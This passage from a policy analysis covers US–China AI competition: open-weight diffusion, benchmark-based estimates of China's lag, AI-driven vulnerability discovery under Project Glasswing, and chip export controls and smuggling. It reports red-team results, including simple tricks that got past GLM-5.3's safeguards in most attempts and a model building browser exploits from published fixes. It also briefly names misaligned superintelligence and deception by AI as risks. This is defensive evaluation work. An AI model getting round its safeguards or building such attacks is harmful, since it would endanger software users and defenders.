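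Amadori and colleagues point to a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) state investment in AI and robotics, announced by the Bank of China, and to reports that Beijing had warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States. The investment is roughly a fifth of what four American technology companies plan to spend in one year, and any government that wanted AI in its factories might spend as much. The travel warnings reportedly reflected fears that the United States would detain AI leaders or press them for secrets, and a government might have those fears without wanting superintelligence.

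Military use, such as the swarms of unmanned vehicles that Anthropic describes, is more worrying but is no more conclusive as evidence that China is racing for AGI, because it requires cheap, reliable AI rather than superintelligence. It would still give American commanders a good reason to want a lead, so showing that China is not in that race would not end the rivalry.

The hardest objection to answer is that intentions can change. The Soviet Union had only a small atomic programme until August 1945, but it started a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and had a bomb four years later. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI in a similar way. Published plans would be slow to show such a change, and Abiri warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and revised rules because its internal debates are closed.

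China can put pressure on American developers without racing. If its companies are only trying to sell useful products but stay several months behind, a careful American developer still has only those months to spend on safety. China's intentions do affect whether an agreement is possible, because a government that mainly wants growth gives up less by accepting limits on the most dangerous systems.

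### What would show that China was racing

Actions that require Beijing to give something up are better evidence of whether it is racing than speeches are. Transformer argues that any serious state effort to build AGI would have to pool the country's compute, and finds no concerted move to do so. An order to combine the chips now divided among China's many developers would be the clearest sign of a race.

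In 2025, China's regulators banned purchases of Nvidia's weakened chips. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get.

Rendall and colleagues look for the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race and do not find it. Moonshot was still publishing full weights in November 2026. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, that alone would prove little, because they might just want customers to pay. The evidence would be much stronger if the state also pooled the companies' chips and restricted what their researchers could publish. How a data centre divides its work between serving customers and developing stronger AI would be more revealing still, but satellites cannot detect this.

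The US government would not pass all these tests for racing either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, even allowing H200 sales to China. The leading US companies fit the description much better, since they keep their best weights secret and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

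## The view that spread cannot be stopped and must be prepared for

Chinese companies keep publishing models that anyone can download. Some writers conclude that any AI capability will reach many actors soon after the first, so safety must not depend on who has it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems are built and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

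In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also called on organisations to prepare for faster AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI hacking skills away from malicious users.

### Why leaders meet dangers first

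*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread widely while the leaders stay ahead. The paper expresses a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute. Better chips and algorithms raise f over time, so the same spending buys more performance.

The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to achieve, so more actors can reach it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders keep gaining abilities that nobody had before.

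Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual all lack some capability X. After one round of improvements, the large developer can build a model that has it. The company can do so after a second round and the individual after a third, by which time the large developer is well past X. The falling-cost formula estimates how long each wait lasts. In practice, leading developers lengthen the waits by increasing their budgets and keeping their best methods secret, while publishing a model's weights ends the waits at once.

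Dangerous abilities should therefore usually appear first at a few large companies that governments can identify. If those companies test their models well, everyone else gets a warning, and the companies can use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models spread.

Pilz and colleagues see several ways this could fail. A developer may release a model without noticing what it can do. Some dangerous systems may need little compute, so a small laboratory might build a harmful biological model with no warning from the leaders. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as the language model GPT-3. Followers also catch up where extra performance stops being useful, although leaders could still run many more copies of their models.

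### A buffer in which to adapt

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, built a strategy around this interval. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She agrees that terrorists would use such AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks trying to deny it to them indefinitely would fail and would greatly reduce freedom.

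Her reason is that the frontier and a fixed capability call for different policies. A government can watch the frontier, because only a few enormous clusters can reach it. The ability to help a novice make smallpox is a fixed capability, and it keeps getting cheaper. She writes that export controls can limit how many actors build giant clusters, but they cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, about the number Kimi K3 needs. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium required for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

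Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between learning what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and their being able to do it. She supports delaying open releases by months or years to lengthen the buffer. Better testing and forecasting also lengthen it by giving earlier warning. She thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making them.

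Governments could use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop drugs that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their networks. Toner offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity. She also warns that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

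### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more opposed to restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a thief, and the difference is visible only in the other software they use. They would therefore put the main defences at the points attacks reach, such as email filters, browsers and suppliers of laboratory materials.

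They also think non-proliferation is brittle. A leak of weights or a cheaper training method could defeat it overnight, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. If only a few companies may build models, many products will share the same flaws, and one attack could work against all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as the capacity to deal with harm, which includes making harm less likely after a shock such as a leak. Early warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who want to adopt AI would be useful however AI develops. They also favour open releases, though more cautiously, and acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

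They returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their main precedent is a family of tools that find software flaws automatically, on a scale no human can match. These tools have been free to download for years, and defenders gained most from them because they know their own systems best. But the two authors do not expect a smooth transition, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Early internet worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

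Resilience also takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor say the US government handles badly. This is a serious weakness in their plan, because no single order can secure every hospital, while one order from Washington was enough to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The case for open weights

Many supporters of open weights regard publishing them as a form of defence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also warns about the dangers, lists several benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and rely on it, because no supplier can alter or withdraw it. Safety researchers can study its weights. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude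 Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. At those prices, both a small hospital and a criminal could afford to test the hospital's network for weaknesses.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay published by DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and so makes it safer, and accuses closed developers of lobbying against cheaper competitors. The comparison with open-source software is limited. Most users of a program want the fix when its maintainers repair a flaw, but attackers who can get round a model's safeguards will keep the old copy even if a safer version is released.

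The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use limits on access as political leverage over companies, and discusses the June order against Anthropic as a possible case. This concern applies even if open models do not improve security.

### Project Glasswing

Hacking is the first danger for which the whole sequence has happened in public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks on them without human help. Anthropic gave early access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, and did not release the model to the public.

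In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. But Barry implies in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker. Either way, defenders had a head start of roughly five months. Fasano's team also used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

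During such a head start, defenders have to find each flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and get users to install it. AI made finding flaws far faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and in those projects the later steps fell far behind the finding of flaws.

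| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | About September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The first column combines Anthropic's update with dashboard figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The second comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, while its detailed list showed 202. Even the higher number is about 22 fixes a week over the summer. At that pace, fixing the flaws already reported would take about a year and a half.

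The work could go only as fast as people could check and fix the flaws. Experts normally reproduced a flaw before Anthropic reported it, but by 22 May Anthropic had also sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked flaws at their request. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Claude also overrated the danger, scoring 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% of the same flaws in those categories. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Companies fixed their own code faster, and Anthropic's customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker Claude model that was already on sale.

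Even a finished fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 while posing as an unskilled hacker. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, the model built web pages that could steal files from anyone who visited them in Firefox. It defeated all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 of compute each and within two days. For the latest versions it also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

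Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute, so strong defences can still hold, at least against this model. Ament and colleagues advise developers to ship fixes sooner and keep them private until then. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but an attacker who needs two days still has most of the week to attack.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has consistently defended open weights. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that hacking was a harder case than earlier scares. A few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked. After "Black October", a burst of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous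 and that "fine" might undersell the turbulence.

His moderate version fits the evidence so far. More disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI-assisted campaigns observed by August relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems. But two months is too short to show that the danger has passed.

### Dangers that may have no defence

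The main objection is that some dangers may have no fix. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one model, for which even a somewhat better model may not easily find a cure. Some defenses also take longer to deploy. A software company can update millions of machines overnight, but vaccinating millions of people takes much longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a terrorist with an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps, all of which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. This is a good answer as long as the materials, equipment and skill stay scarce. Controlling materials is also a kind of non-proliferation, and it works better than controlling models because physical goods can't be downloaded.

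But screening has to catch nearly every attempt, because one engineered virus could kill millions. An email filter is still useful if it misses a few frauds. The drugs and stockpiles Toner describes would limit the damage if screening failed, but they would probably take years to prepare, and the head start on hacking lasted about five months.

Preparing for a misaligned system that acts against everyone is harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that it may turn out to be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones, and they treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that better AI will help to detect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of their premises, including the claim that advanced AI will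 be slow to spread through society. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on users being careful, and some will not be if AI spreads widely.

Pilz and colleagues do not think defence would be enough if the most capable models are hard to control, because leading developers could not safely use them as defenders. Developers who stopped to make the models safe would also lose some of their lead, and others could still build them. Pilz and colleagues would then consider a coordinated pause, which they expect to work only while few actors have the capability. Toner leaves AI takeover out of her argument because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools and none of living with machines smarter than themselves.

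Preparation therefore works best against fraud and attacks on well-maintained software, because each failure is usually survivable and defenders can learn from it. It does less for hospitals and others that are slow to repair their systems, and it would protect against engineered pathogens only with a much longer buffer than defenders had against hacking. It offers very little against a misaligned superintelligence, unless Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk may not exist. It is possible to prepare for spread while also slowing it, as Toner does in supporting delayed releases. At the pace of summer 2026, each extra month of delay would have let open-source maintainers fix about a hundred more flaws.

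## How far behind the leaders the others are

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI trailed American AI in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. A careful developer could do a good deal of testing in eight months but very little in six weeks. The estimates differ partly because some rely on easy tests and others on hard ones. Few of them cover how long a rival would need to catch up.

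### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

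p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all its results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. To measure how far behind a Chinese model is, CAISI finds an older American model with about the same ability and counts the months between their releases.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored 800, and OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The nearest American match was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

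Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works in a similar way. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The index can therefore compare models that have not all taken the same tests. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. That average appears to predate the releases of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

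The lag of any single model is less certain, because scores rise in jumps when companies release new models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro, and more than eight months behind if compared with GPT-5. Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, wider than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

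### Why a gap of 2.7% can mean five months

Stanford University's AI Index uses a ranking based on which of two models' answers to the same request people prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which on the scale such rankings normally use means people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing people's preferences.

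The number of months depends on how fast the leaders are improving. The top American score was about 1,406 in February 2025 and rose about 7.5 points a month over the next thirteen months. At that pace, gaining 40 points takes a little over five months. This rough conversion brings Stanford's figure close to Epoch AI's. On this ranking, the gap had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed by just 0.4%. The AI Index nevertheless described the gap as "effectively closed", a phrase quoted in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

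Gaps also look small when a test is too easy, since two models that both score nearly 100% may still differ greatly on harder work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the following scores for GLM-5.2, released in June, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school contest mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 95.0% |
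| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The Chinese model has a slightly higher average score on the mathematics and science questions, but Mythos Preview scores roughly two to three times as high on PortBench and ExploitBench. These harder tasks are closer to the work that makes advanced AI dangerous or commercially valuable, so they better measure the lead that matters for safety.

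### Two studies of hacking

Britain's AISI measured how long hacking skill takes to reach models that anyone can download. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest would suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest normally require an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. In separate tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 to be four months behind on hacking, but six months behind overall.

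AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. Getting from first entry to stealing data takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

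AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. From both kinds of test, it estimates that the newer open-weight models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer models had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not show how long open-weight models would take to repeat those jumps.

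Kimi K3 was released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of models' skill at building web pages. Six days later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a less favorable picture.

The main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a flawed version of the software and builds the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved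 it on an average of 20.

In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Counting steps understates how far behind Kimi K3 was, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

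The institutes called these results preliminary and did not state the lag in months. They ran only a few tests, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do. Even so, a one-in-ten success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying against poorly defended networks.

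### Tuning to the tests

There are several estimates of how far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each trail the leading models. One, from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by a weighted average of test scores.

| Basis of the estimate | GLM-5.2, months behind | DeepSeek V4 Pro, months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results (coding only for GLM-5.2) | Up to 2 | About 2 |
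| Artificial Analysis' earlier index, from yaroslavvb | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 | 5 |
| CAISI, all subjects | 6 | 8 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Just under 7 | 7 or more |

The lag looks shortest in the developers' own results. A developer can choose which results to publish and train a model on tasks that resemble the public tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some whose questions DeepSeek could not have seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in American leadership, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. However, AISI's network simulation produced a similar result.

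In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its ranking. On the old version, the best open-weight model was 6 points behind the leader in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the gap later fell to 3. The new version takes 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it, the gap widened to 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, at 46. The best models available to download scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

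Artificial Analysis (2026) had said in September that it wanted more private tests to prevent gaming. Tuning to public tests probably explains some of the change, but it can't explain all of it because the new tests are also harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first in one of the nine tests, which involves using a computer's command line. It did much worse at scientific research tasks, scoring 34% to the leader's 63%.

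By contrast, Bloomberg Intelligence's figures suggested that the gap was small and shrinking. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave its estimate for June, and by early October the estimate was about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Less than three weeks later, an updated V4.1 Flash was among the models that scored 32 on the new index.

In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) asked in December why American models were pulling ahead again. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had 62. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47 and ranked twelfth overall, after ranking fourth on the old version of the index. New tests widened the gap between the top American and Chinese models from 3 points to 12, and newer American models caused most of the rise from 12 to 18. That second part of the gap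 may shrink when Chinese developers release their next models.

### The time needed to catch up

Each of these lags is the age of the American model that a Chinese model has matched. Matching today's best American model could take longer. According to Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models since January 2026 have been four months behind on average and 8 points behind, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain, so a follower improving at OpenAI's pace would need about twice as long as the four-month lag suggests.

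The analyst scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, but only about a month and a half on the older Artificial Analysis index. The same analyst projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's general ability 8.6 months after that model's release if Moonshot kept up its own pace, or after 11 months if the Chinese frontier as a whole kept to its trend. These projections assume steady progress, although a follower might speed up, and the score for Mythos Preview is an estimate.

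Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the leaders and probably six. In *On Kimi K3*, he added that the lag had shortened but that "the months are denser now", meaning that each one brings more progress. A leading developer can therefore be further ahead in ability than before but have less time to test its systems.

Release dates also don't show what companies use internally. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't compare them with the leaders' internal models. These internal models matter most in a race to build the first dangerous system, but the open-weight lag is a better guide to how far behind criminals are if they need weights they can download.

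Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to improve their performance. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai in its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. Mowshowitz, however, suspects that Kimi K3's published scores overstate its performance in ordinary work, because they come from its most expensive setting.

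GLM-5.3 had matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking by mid-August, about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. By early December there was no clear sign that any Chinese model had done the same in general ability, and scaling01's earliest central projection for when one would is late December. GLM-5.3 was among the models that scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' October ranking, so a developer can come close to the leaders in one dangerous skill while remaining far behind them in most other work.

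## Whether chip controls hold rivals back

In British and American government tests, leading Chinese models released between April and June 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones. Supporters of chip controls believe the lag would be shorter without them, and longer if Washington enforced them properly. Critics believe Chinese developers got the chips they needed anyway, or learned to manage with fewer. Which side is right depends on how many restricted chips Chinese developers have been able to use, and how much better their models would have been with more.

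### From the A100 to the H200

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for any chip that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, at 4,992 and 600. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers had acquired nearly 200,000 A100s over two years, which the rule let them keep. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links. An H800 could calculate about as fast as the banned H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

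The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow enough to stay within the limits but had plenty of fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models.

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive restricted chips in any country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Alibaba, for example, would have needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them there from someone else. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more chipmaking machines and to high-bandwidth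 memory, which AI processors need in large amounts.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to manage the supply of chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained barred from buying them. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

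Policy on direct sales to China then changed direction several times. According to Epoch AI, the government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025. By July the White House was defending H20 sales, and in December it agreed to sales of the stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for H200 applications with case-by-case review, a cap on volume and screening of customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in March 2026 that the rule could let through a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. But only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The large legal sales that both camps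 argued about had hardly begun, so they cannot explain how well Chinese models did in 2026.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad until late 2026. After the release of Kimi K3 in July drew attention to the practice, an American agency began to map how they did it, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule that changed this came in November, days after a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

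The rule restricts exports of the chips, since export law covers the movement of goods more clearly than it covers cloud services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way. The requirement also covers a data centre that buys chips to serve permitted customers and later switches to serving Chinese companies.

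"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing power, as measured in the 2022 rule. That is about 760 H100s or about 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. At the speed assumed for earlier examples, 760 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in under four months but would need about 50 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. The threshold therefore leaves room for small developers and blocks frontier training. Sites that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected owners. This would help it serve customers, but the chips would be hard to combine into one large training run.

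Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule treats as likely routes to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and data centres can keep running recommendation systems for Chinese shopping and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules. The rule also formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

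*SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the forecasting firm's work, reports that the rule gives qualifying shipments already on their way on 19 November until 21 December 2026 to arrive, and gives data centres already above the threshold until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January, so it may still change the terms. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

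Suppliers acted before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

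One large gap remains, because Chinese companies can still legally use data centres inside the United States, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Congress could close it. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), would give the bureau explicit power over cloud access. Other bills still before Congress deal with the hardware:

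- The MATCH Act would restrict key chipmaking machines for the whole of China instead of for listed companies. Washington would first ask its allies to do the same, and would act alone if they refused.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry some means of detecting diversion. One option is a location check, though Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, notes that the cost and value of such checks are still in question.
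- The SCALE Act would bar sales of advanced chips for which China has no large-scale equivalent of its own.

### How many chips got through

Smugglers usually need a buyer who looks legitimate. A little-known company in Southeast Asia orders servers, and a middleman sends them on to China. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected recent prosecutions in April 2026. In one scheme, involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, warehouse workers relabelled the chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. In another case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers, using dummy machines to deceive auditors. Grunewald adds that the Bangkok company said to have received those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only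 a few hundred.

Smuggling seems to have grown as the rules tightened. According to Epoch AI, a late-2023 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found relatively little of it but expected more. Allen told Congress in *Written Testimony* that by mid-2024 journalists had interviewed people in eight separate networks, each with evidence of having moved more than $100 million worth of H100s. Smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto other machines. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded in June 2025 that the trade was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) used government and trade records to trace restricted chips to Chinese universities.

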